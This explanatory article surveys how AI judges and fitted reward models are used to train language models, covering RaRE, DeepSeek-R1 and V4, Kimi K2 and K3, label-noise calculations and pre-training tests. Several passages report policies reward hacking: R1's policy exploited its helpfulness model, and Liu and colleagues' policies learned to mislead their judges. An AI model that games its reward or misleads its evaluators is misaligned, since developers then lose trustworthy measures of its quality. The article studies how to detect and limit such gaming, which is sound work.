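How much the developer gives up by keeping judge labels for measurement only depends on the quality being trained. For factual questions, Yue and Vance found that training with a judge helped little. Even graders that knew the answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. They also tried a reward with no judge or answer key, which favoured the most common answer among samples taken from the model before training. On average, training on this reward gave scores within 0.2 points of training on the answer key, on a 100-point scale.

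But preferences about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the model's answers to new questions also became longer. Tone and organisation are part of form too, so a model can probably learn a judge's preferences about them, whether those preferences are good or bad. A program can't easily check these qualities, so a judge is most useful in training where verifiable rewards are weakest. A developer who wants better writing therefore has good reason to use one judge in the reward and keep a different one for measurement.

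Disagreement between judges can also be useful in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues tested a method called RaRE, which uses two judges to score each answer against a rubric. Each judge gives a probability to every rating from 1 to 5. RaRE averages the two expected ratings, giving each a weight of

1 / (1 + variance of the judge's rating)

A judge certain of a 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 3.67.

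If the two ratings are too far apart, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to that prompt, so the policy learns nothing from it. For medicine, the largest allowed gap was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two pairs of judges. The table shows the policies' scores on HealthBench.

| Judges and method | Better judge alone (%) | Both judges (%) | Both, disagreements dropped (%) |
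|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 33.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.4 |

Adding a second judge helped only after the researchers dropped the cases where the two judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but RaRE still ranked first when an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded them.

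The size of the gain is less certain. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 33.0% with a limit of 30% of the scale, but only 30.1% with a limit of 25% and 27.3% with 35%. Without any filtering it scored 31.4%. Differences this large between similar settings suggest that chance affected the scores. Liu and colleagues also chose the limit using prompts from the benchmark on which they reported the result. On GPQA Diamond, they chose it on one half of the questions and tested on the other, where RaRE scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge. That difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

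RaRE cannot detect a bias that both judges share. It can also discard an answer because one judge correctly flagged a danger that the other missed. Liu and colleagues advise developers to audit the trained policies separately, and suggest using RaRE as the reward and a panel like Mahmoud and colleagues' as the check.

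## What have AI developers chosen in practice?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers that release their models' weights, use programs to score answers wherever a program can check them. For other tasks, DeepSeek trained reward models for R1 in 2025, but by V4 in 2026 it had stopped using reward models that give each answer a single score. For these tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2 compares and ranks its own answers.

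| Model | Tasks scored mainly by programs | Scorer for open-ended tasks | What the scorer learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Maths, code, logic | Fitted reward models for helpfulness and safety | DeepSeek-V3's preference labels, and answers marked safe or unsafe |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Maths, science, logic, code | The policy, comparing answers against rubrics | Preference datasets, then answers to verifiable tasks |
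| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Tasks that are easy to verify | The policy, judging against rubrics | Reinforcement learning with a small set of human annotations |

### DeepSeek-R1 and its helpfulness model

R1's developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because policies had hacked such models. They also wanted to avoid retraining a reward model during the run, which takes a lot of compute and complicates the training pipeline.

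DeepSeek-R1's developers had no rule for helpfulness, so they trained a reward model on labels from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model as R1. V3 was a good judge by the standards of the time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it scored 87.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o tested (86.7%). A majority vote of six verdicts raised V3's score to 89.6%. Lee and colleagues had found that averaging repeated verdicts made their judge worse, so whether repetition helps seems to depend on the judge.

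For R1, the developers asked V3 to compare each pair of answers four times, randomly choosing which answer came first, and averaged the verdicts. If each choice was independent, about one pair in eight would have appeared in the same order all four times, so some position bias would have remained. They kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1, and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs.

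Discarding close pairs removes many unreliable labels, but it also leaves fewer training examples of small differences. The reward model may need those examples to compare similar answers that the policy writes to the same prompt.

The labels were probably a small part of the cost. Four verdicts on each of the 66,000 pairs make 264,000 judge calls, which would cost $528 at the illustrative price of $0.002 each, plus the cost of labelling the discarded pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1, after R1-Zero, cost $82,000 in GPU time. The reward model was large because it had the same architecture as R1, plus an output layer for the score.

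The helpfulness model scored only R1's final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the reasoning as well. It learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and scored each answer individually. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and answers to it received only that set's reward.

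The developers also used a program to reward one preference, for reasoning in a single language. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so they rewarded R1 for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. They accepted the lower coding scores because people found the reasoning easier to read.

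### Limiting exposure to the reward model

The helpfulness model was also vulnerable to reward hacking. In one run, its reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems from Codeforces, a skill the helpfulness model was not meant to measure.

The developers responded by adding general prompts with preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning. This was a reasonable precaution, because Gao and colleagues had found that stopping early limits overoptimisation about as well as a drift penalty does.

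The table shows scores before and after each of R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round used rule-based rewards, and the second added the preference rewards at the end. The developers fine-tuned the model between rounds, so the second round's starting scores differ from the first round's final scores.

| Benchmark | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
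| ArenaHard (%) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 → 1,687 | 1,746 → 2,029 |

Training on reasoning alone had barely improved scores on the two chat benchmarks, so the general prompts and preference rewards probably produced most of the later gains. But AI judges score both benchmarks, and V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that judges prefer when given that prompt. Coding also improved in the second round, so 400 steps of preference rewards did not cause the overall decline seen in the run with reward hacking.

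R1's developers described scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge. For these tasks, they used human annotation to create examples for supervised training and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

### DeepSeek-V4 drops the single-number model

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based verifiers and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the developers wrote rubric-guided training tasks and used the policy itself as a generative reward model. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer, much as Lu and colleagues did in URPO.

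The developers say that single-number reward models traditionally need extensive human annotation, whereas V4 needed only a small, varied set of annotations. This can't be the whole explanation, because R1's helpfulness model was trained on V3's labels rather than on human preferences. The reward hacking they saw with R1 may have been another reason.

V4's developers also credit the new judge with robust scoring and better performance because it can reason about an answer before scoring it, but they don't compare it with a fitted model. The best support for their claim comes from URPO's experiments, where training with a generative reward model produced a better policy than training with a single-number model fitted to the same preference datasets. However, those experiments used much smaller models, and V4's judge was trained on different data.

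Using one model to both write and judge answers keeps the judge up to date with the policy but makes it less independent. If the model wrongly treats a confident tone as a sign of quality, it may write confident answers and then reward them. Human annotations can correct this only if they include cases where the confident answer is worse.

V4 also separates tasks that R1 had combined in its last round. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with its own rewards. More than ten of these specialists then taught the final model through on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, writes an answer, and the training compares its probability for every possible next token with a specialist's. The quantity to minimise is

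loss = Σ weight × KL(student ‖ specialist)

where the sum runs over the specialists and each weight reflects that specialist's importance. For a mathematics problem, the student learns mainly from the mathematics specialist. This gives it detailed feedback on every token, whereas a reward usually gives one number for a whole answer.

DeepSeek replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in its earlier pipeline with distillation. The developers say distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from training on many kinds of reward together. The final model has no reward to exploit at this stage, but it can still copy bad habits that a specialist model learned from its own judge.

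### Kimi K2 judges itself

*Kimi K2* (2025) calls its collection of checkable tasks a "Verifiable Rewards Gym", although AI judges do some of the checking. For mathematics, science and logic, the developers collected problems with known answers and kept the moderately difficult ones. For code, they used unit tests, including human-written ones from the pretraining data, and built software-repair tasks from GitHub issues and pull requests. They could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

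For instruction following, the developers used programs to check requirements such as length and an AI judge to check those that depended on meaning. They also checked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. They trained a judge to find sentences that made factual claims without evidence in the supplied material, and used it as a reward model for faithfulness. In safety work, another judge used a rubric to decide whether an attack prompt had produced an unsafe answer.

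For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them. It uses three kinds of rubric:

- core rubrics, which express the values the developers want in the assistant;
- prescriptive rubrics, which are meant to prevent reward hacking;
- rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular instructions.

Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 determines how much weight the others get. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge weighed the criteria itself.

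Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge during supervised fine-tuning, using a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. It used the preference labels to train a judge that compares answers, rather than a model that returns a single number.

During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the judge with the policy's answers to verifiable problems. Suppose K2 answers 77 and 75 when asked twice for the sum of the primes below 20. A program can confirm that 77 is correct, which gives the judge a reliable example of a better answer. These examples take little effort to produce and always come from the current policy, so the developers avoid much of the work of relabelling.

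It is less clear how far this helps with tasks that a program can't check. Learning to recognise wrong sums may make a judge more careful about facts and logic, but it teaches it little about whether a condolence letter is tactful. The developers say the improvement carries over to subjective tasks, and they credit the whole framework with gains in areas such as creative writing. They don't separate the effect of updating the judge from those of the rubrics and the original preference data.

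Two features of K2's training may also have made its judge harder to exploit. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for a group of answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in reward as GRPO can. The developers also set a token limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. They did this mainly to reduce the cost of running the model, but it also limits how much a policy can gain from a judge that favours long answers.

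### From one judge to many comparisons

Moonshot extended the approach in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and generative reward models for general requests. Moonshot also used the generative reward models in addition to verified rewards for coding and search agents. For example, tests can show that a program works, while a generative reward model judges whether the response has the right amount of detail or whether a web page looks good. To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task.

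K2.5 also learned from images, where a program can often give partial credit without a judge. When the policy outlines an object, its reward is the area shared by its outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover together. If the outlines are the same size and half of each overlaps the other, the reward is one third.

In July 2026, *Kimi K3* introduced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe its judge as an agent that writes a rubric, then ranks candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

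With eight answers, a simple knockout tournament takes 7 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. But even with a perfect judge, a knockout reliably identifies only the best answer. The second-best has a 3 in 7 chance of being in the same half of the draw as the best, which would eliminate it before the final.

Repeating the tournament with a new draw reduces this problem. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes Tournament-GRPO, which runs three shuffled tournaments for each group of eight answers, or 21 comparisons. With a perfect judge, the second-best answer would miss all three finals only about 8% of the time. Three tournaments use only a quarter fewer comparisons than judging every pair of eight answers, but the saving grows with the group. For 16 answers, they take 45 comparisons instead of 120.

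The developer then has to turn the ranking into rewards. One formula in *RankBuffer* gives the answer in position s among n answers

reward = 2(n − s) / (n − 1) − 1

The answer ranked first of eight gets a reward of 1, the second gets 0.71 and the last gets −1, regardless of how much the answers differ in quality. If all eight are almost equally good, the policy still learns to strongly prefer the first over the last, even if the order is mostly chance.

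Some evidence suggests that ranking suits judges that reason. *RRC* (2026) argues that these judges are better at ranking answers than at scoring each one, and reports more accurate and reliable rewards on six benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a better policy with pairwise comparisons than with separate ratings. Neither result shows how much the tournament contributed to K3.

### Preference labels remain in use

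The recipes from DeepSeek and Moonshot don't show that developers in general have abandoned fitted reward models. Agnihotri and Kapoor write that Bradley–Terry models "remain the default" among learned rewards, although they don't say how many developers use them. R1 is the clearest example here of a large model trained against a reward model that outputs a single score and was fitted to an AI judge's labels.

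Tulu 3's developers trained the model with DPO on pairs of responses rated by GPT-4o before training it with verifiable rewards. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA fitted a fast reward model to yes-or-no principles, but used the slower generative version to train a policy.

Developers' reports are better evidence of what the developers chose than of whether it was the best choice. V4 differs from R1 in its base model, data, judge and method of combining skills, so its better results can't be credited to the judge alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the V4, K2 and K3 reports don't state whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

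Companies that keep their model weights private usually disclose less about their rewards, so published recipes come disproportionately from developers of open-weight models. The leading closed models may use quite different rewards. Anthropic described fitting a reward model to AI labels in *Constitutional AI* in 2022, but the paper doesn't show how it trains its current Claude models.

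## When is preference data worth fitting?

Fitting a reward model is worthwhile when the labels are accurate and numerous enough to learn from, cover the answers the policy now writes, and contain information the developer couldn't simply put in a judge's prompt. AI judges have made it cheap to collect many labels, but not to meet the other three conditions. A reward model's benchmark score is weak evidence about any of those three, so it makes sense to run a few inexpensive tests before a long training run.

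### How many labels does a noisy judge need?

Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer at random with probability e. Count a label as +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it doesn't. The average label is then (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, so the errors weaken the signal by that factor. The scatter from everything else that differs between answers stays about the same. Precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about

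1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels as with a judge that is never wrong. The table applies this to the two judges in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, treating every disagreement with the human raters as a random error, and to some round figures.

| How often the judge is right | Labels needed per perfect label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 78.0% (PaLM 2 L) | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 62.7% (PaLM 2 XS) | 15.5 |
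| 60% | 25 |
| 55% | 100 |

By this measure, 92,000 labels from the large judge are worth about 29,000 perfect ones, and 92,000 from the small judge are worth about 5,900. The small judge is better value only if its labels cost less than about a fifth as much as the large judge's.

The human labels contain errors too. Raters in this collection agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. If two equally careful raters agree on 75% of pairs, each is wrong on about 15%, so some of the judge's apparent errors are the raters' mistakes. Correcting for this halves both factors, to about 1.6 and 8. This correction is probably too large, because Lee and colleagues tested the judges on pairs where the human rater felt confident.

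The formula also assumes that every label is equally unreliable, which is rarely true. PaLM 2 XS picked the same position on 56% of pairs when the two responses were swapped. If those verdicts were pure guesses, the judge must have been right on about 79% of the other pairs to reach 62.7% overall. Dropping the guesses would leave only 44% of the labels, but a developer would then need to collect about 7 labels, instead of 15.5, to match one perfect label. Soft labels give much of the same benefit without discarding any labels.

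Safety judges also make errors unevenly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on answers from 16 small models. The two gave the same label to 75% of answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and to 81% on Simple Safety Tests. Ambiguous labels were most common on harder prompts and on answers that were badly written or hard to interpret. A developer can therefore use two judges and have people review the answers on which they disagree. One judge's ambiguous labels are a less reliable guide to which answers need review. On Simple Safety Tests, the judges gave opposite verdicts on 11% of answers, while on 8% one judge labeled the answer ambiguous and the other gave a definite verdict.

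The formula doesn't cover consistent errors, which more labels can't average out. If people prefer the longer answer in 78% of comparisons, a judge that always picks the longer answer would agree with them as often as PaLM 2 L did, and the formula would again give 3.2 labels per perfect one. But a reward model fitted to that judge's labels would learn only to prefer longer answers.

A judge that always picks the longer answer can have the same overall agreement rate as a good but slightly careless judge. To tell them apart, the developer has to sort the pairs, for example by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The careless judge would agree with people about 78% of the time in both groups, while the other would always agree when people preferred the longer answer and never when they preferred the shorter one. The same check works for headings, confident wording and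 topic.

### A task on which judges are too weak

Current AI judges can't reproduce some human preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

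The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others were all close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

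If labels are right 60% of the time, a developer would need 25 of them to match one perfect label, compared with 3.4 from a researcher who is right 77% of the time. The figure of 25 is uncertain because the margin of error on each model's score is about ten points. At 70% accuracy, the developer would need 6.3 labels, and at 50% the labels would contain no information.

The average may understate the problem for training. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% average come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would depend on comparisons like these. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but Baig and colleagues found a plausible cause. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered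 the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. A reward model fitted to the models' labels would probably learn this bias, because it is consistent.

Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. This helps a developer who labels pairs in advance more than one who needs a verdict on every answer, because slow, expensive reasoning is more practical when it's done only once. However, no model came near the researchers' level at any effort setting.

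People also found the task hard. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, with agreement at 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher felt strongly confident in the revised judgement. Requiring a gap of at least two points raised it further, to 83% for proposals on the same question.

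Such labels are slow to collect. By the study's timetable, four researchers would have spent about 90 hours reading and discussing the proposals, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. At that rate, the 2,000 or so labels that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than guessing would take about 2,000 hours. Labels this scarce are better used to test judges than to fit a reward model from scratch.

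The discussion transcripts also suggest that collecting more labels would resolve only some of the disagreements. Misreading accounted for 17% of them, and more raters would average out these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty or practicality should count. With more labels, a reward model would learn the raters' average opinion, which might not match any individual rater's.

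### Making human labels go further

When human labels are scarce, AI judges can extend them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified a limited set of preferences, which language models then used as guidance for labelling and filtering a much larger set. The researchers collected 40 million pairs, kept 26 million, and fitted eight reward models ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On release, the models led seven reward-model benchmarks.

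How human and AI labels are combined seems to matter. Lee and colleagues pooled them, fitting one reward model to both kinds of preference on summaries. The resulting policy beat the fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pooling adds the judge's biases to the data along with its labels. In the Skywork approach, human verdicts help decide which AI labels to trust.

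Another response is to fit a general reward model first and adapt it to each new task. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a generative reward model this way, in four stages:

1. They took 40,500 preference pairs with written human feedback and trained a model to explain why a given label was right.
2. This model wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs from public datasets, and the reward model learned from the labels and explanations together.
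3. The reward model labelled 1.5 million new pairs in three rounds, the other model explained each label, and the reward model trained again on the enlarged set.
4. They fine-tuned the reward model on the original 40,500 pairs.

The third stage could easily have trained the reward model on its own mistakes. To limit this, the researchers had the model judge each pair several times and took the majority verdict. They also discarded labels below a confidence threshold and explanations that were too long or badly formed. These filters remove unstable verdicts, but if the model is confidently wrong every time, its label still passes both the vote and the threshold.

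The 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench. An ordinary single-number reward model fitted to the same labelled data scored 76.0%, and a generative one scored 79.2%. The benefit was largest on a new task with few labels. After training on 1,000 preference pairs about science and engineering, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative reward model trained on those pairs alone.

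So a developer may need only a thousand labels for a new task if someone has already collected a million for other tasks. The 17-point advantage may also be inflated, because the science pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the 40,500 pairs with feedback, and GRAM-R² may have already learned from some of them. Wang and colleagues found that it resisted overoptimisation when choosing the best of up to about 30 answers, but a full reinforcement learning run applies far more optimisation pressure.

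### What can't a prompt supply?

Even accurate labels aren't worth fitting if the judge already has the same information. Lambert argues that most developers need to train their own judge only for tasks that depend on private information. This seems right for generative judges, but a single-number reward model takes less compute per score, which can be enough reason to fit one.

Private information could be a law firm's view of which arguments persuade a particular court, or a tax department's record of which answers its clients had to query. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer in this position. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson models for law, tax and journalism by further training open-weight Qwen models, and it paid specialists in those fields for their expertise. The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, while the whole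 development cost about $40 million, including staff, experiments and specialists. For a developer like this, fitting a reward model costs little compared with obtaining judgements worth fitting.

Thomson's developers used outside open-weight models as judges and report that their own models eventually surpassed those judges. A policy that is better than its judge at legal work may write answers whose merits the judge can't recognise. Specialists' labels on those answers would then contain information that no prompt could get from the judge.

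Before fitting anything, a developer should try putting the private knowledge in the judge's prompt. This works best for knowledge that people can state as rules. On TASTE, most models did better when they received the rubric the researchers had used. Sample judgements were less useful. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5, and the models often used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt reduced the judge's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%. For judging harmlessness, however, adding two examples to a simpler prompt raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

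Fitting is more promising when the knowledge is spread over thousands of cases and nobody can say exactly what distinguishes the good ones. Lambert describes preference training in similar terms, as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. To check whether fitting helps, the developer can set aside a few hundred of the specialists' labels, fit a reward model to the rest, and give the judge the best prompt anyone can write. If the prompted judge predicts the held-out labels as well as the reward model does, training on the other labels has added nothing beyond the prompt, and the only remaining reason to fit is cost.

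### Why is benchmark accuracy a weak guide?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher score. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models fitted to human labels and to AI labels, then trained a policy with each.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels (%) | Accuracy, AI labels (%) | Better policy, according to people |
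|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 | No difference |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 | 67.8 | No significant difference |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | AI labels |

The reward models fitted to human labels were more accurate on every task, but none of them produced a better policy. This is partly because the test pairs came from the same collections as the human training labels, which gave those models an advantage in the test but not in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer can tell whether a reward model is useful only by training a policy with it and having people evaluate the result.

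*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench test. It uses mostly new prompts written by people, and the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The scores predicted how well a reward model would select the best of many finished answers, but they predicted results in reinforcement learning less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning if it came from a different model family than the policy.

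Whether preference data is worth fitting also depends on the task. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model was a much weaker reward than a large prompted judge in mathematics. On open-ended requests it came close to a small prompted judge, and no single benchmark score could have predicted both results.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues prove that small differences can make training very slow, however accurate the reward model is. In each update, an answer moves the policy in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average, so the policy hardly moves when all the scores are nearly equal.

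Suppose four answers, from worst to best, receive these invented scores:

| Reward model | Worst | Third | Second | Best | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 |

Model A is perfectly accurate, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.001, compared with 0.35 for model B. Without rescaling, model B moves the policy about 300 times as far per step, mostly in the right direction. The spread also depends on the policy. A reward model might separate one policy's answers clearly but give another's nearly identical scores, so it can train the first policy well and the second poorly.

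GRPO's rescaling would give model A's best answer an advantage of +1.34, the same as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. That solves the problem only if model A's tiny score differences reflect real differences in quality. A developer using GRPO therefore needs to know how large the differences between answers are relative to the scorer's errors.

### Testing before committing

The first test is whether the judge's scores vary more between different answers than between repeated scorings of the same answer. Thomson's developers ran a check like this, and a simple version takes an afternoon. The policy writes eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and the judge scores every answer four times. Something has to vary between repeats, such as the judge's sampled reasoning, because otherwise the judge may return the same score each time.

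Let w be the variance among repeated scores for one answer, and b the variance among the answers' true average scores for the same prompt. The share of the variation that reflects a real difference in the judge's opinion is

reliability = b / (b + w/k)

where k is the number of scores averaged for each answer. Say the repeats have a variance of 0.64 and the four-score averages have a variance of 0.52. Noise contributes 0.64/4, or 0.16, to the averages, which leaves 0.36 for b. A single score then has a reliability of 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the variation is noise. Averaging four scores raises the reliability to 0.69. The whole test takes 3,200 judge calls, or $6.40 at the illustrative price of $0.002 each.

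A low result doesn't rule out fitting, and may even favour it, because a reward model fitted to many labels averages out some of the noise, while direct judging would need repeated scores for every answer. The fitted model needs its own test, though. It gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeating the scoring would make it look perfectly reliable. The developer can instead fit two models to separate halves of the labels and check whether they rank the policy's answers in the same order.

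Both versions of the test miss consistent bias, since a judge that scores answers by counting words would be extremely consistent. To look for bias, the developer can add padding, headings or a confident opening to some answers and score them again. If padding raises an answer's score by more than the typical gap between two answers' scores, the policy will probably learn to pad.

The next test is whether the labels cover what the policy writes now. The developer samples 500 new pairs from the current policy, has the judge label them in both orders, and compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs and on held-out pairs from the original set. If both sets have 500 pairs, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about four points, so a fall from 75% to 65% would be a clear warning. Some of the fall may occur because the two responses in each new pair are closer in quality.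 Labelling a second sample from the starting policy helps to separate this effect from poor coverage, because those pairs should be about as close in quality but more like the training data.

If the reward model passes, small training runs are the best remaining evidence. Each run starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts and number of steps, but with one of three rewards: random numbers, the judge's own scores, or the reward model fitted to the judge's labels. The random reward is a control, because some models improve whatever the reward. A run of 100 steps with 512 answers per step needs 51,200 scores, which would cost about $102 if the judge scored every answer directly. Each reward should have several runs. A judge from a different model family should compare the results, and people should read a sample.

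If direct judging does no better than random rewards, the judge probably isn't a useful source of labels for this policy. If direct judging works but the reward model doesn't, the problem is in the fitting or the coverage, and fresh labels may solve it. If the two do equally well, the developer can use the break-even calculation to choose the cheaper one. If the reward model does better, the developer has a reason to fit it even if direct judging is affordable. This could happen because the reward model has averaged out the judge's noise, or because its labels include specialists' judgements that the judge wasn't given.

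A short training run can't reveal problems that appear late. Raychev and colleagues' policies began to decline after 130 to 320 steps, and Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to learn to mislead their judges. Best-of-n selection takes little compute and can test the reward model under more optimization pressure before a long run. The developer has the reward model choose the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers to each prompt, and the independent judge evaluates the choices. In Wang and colleagues' tests on programming problems, an older Skywork reward model chose noticeably worse answers as the number of candidates grew. A reward model whose choices get worse with a few dozen candidates is unlikely to remain reliable through a long training run, whatever its benchmark accuracy.
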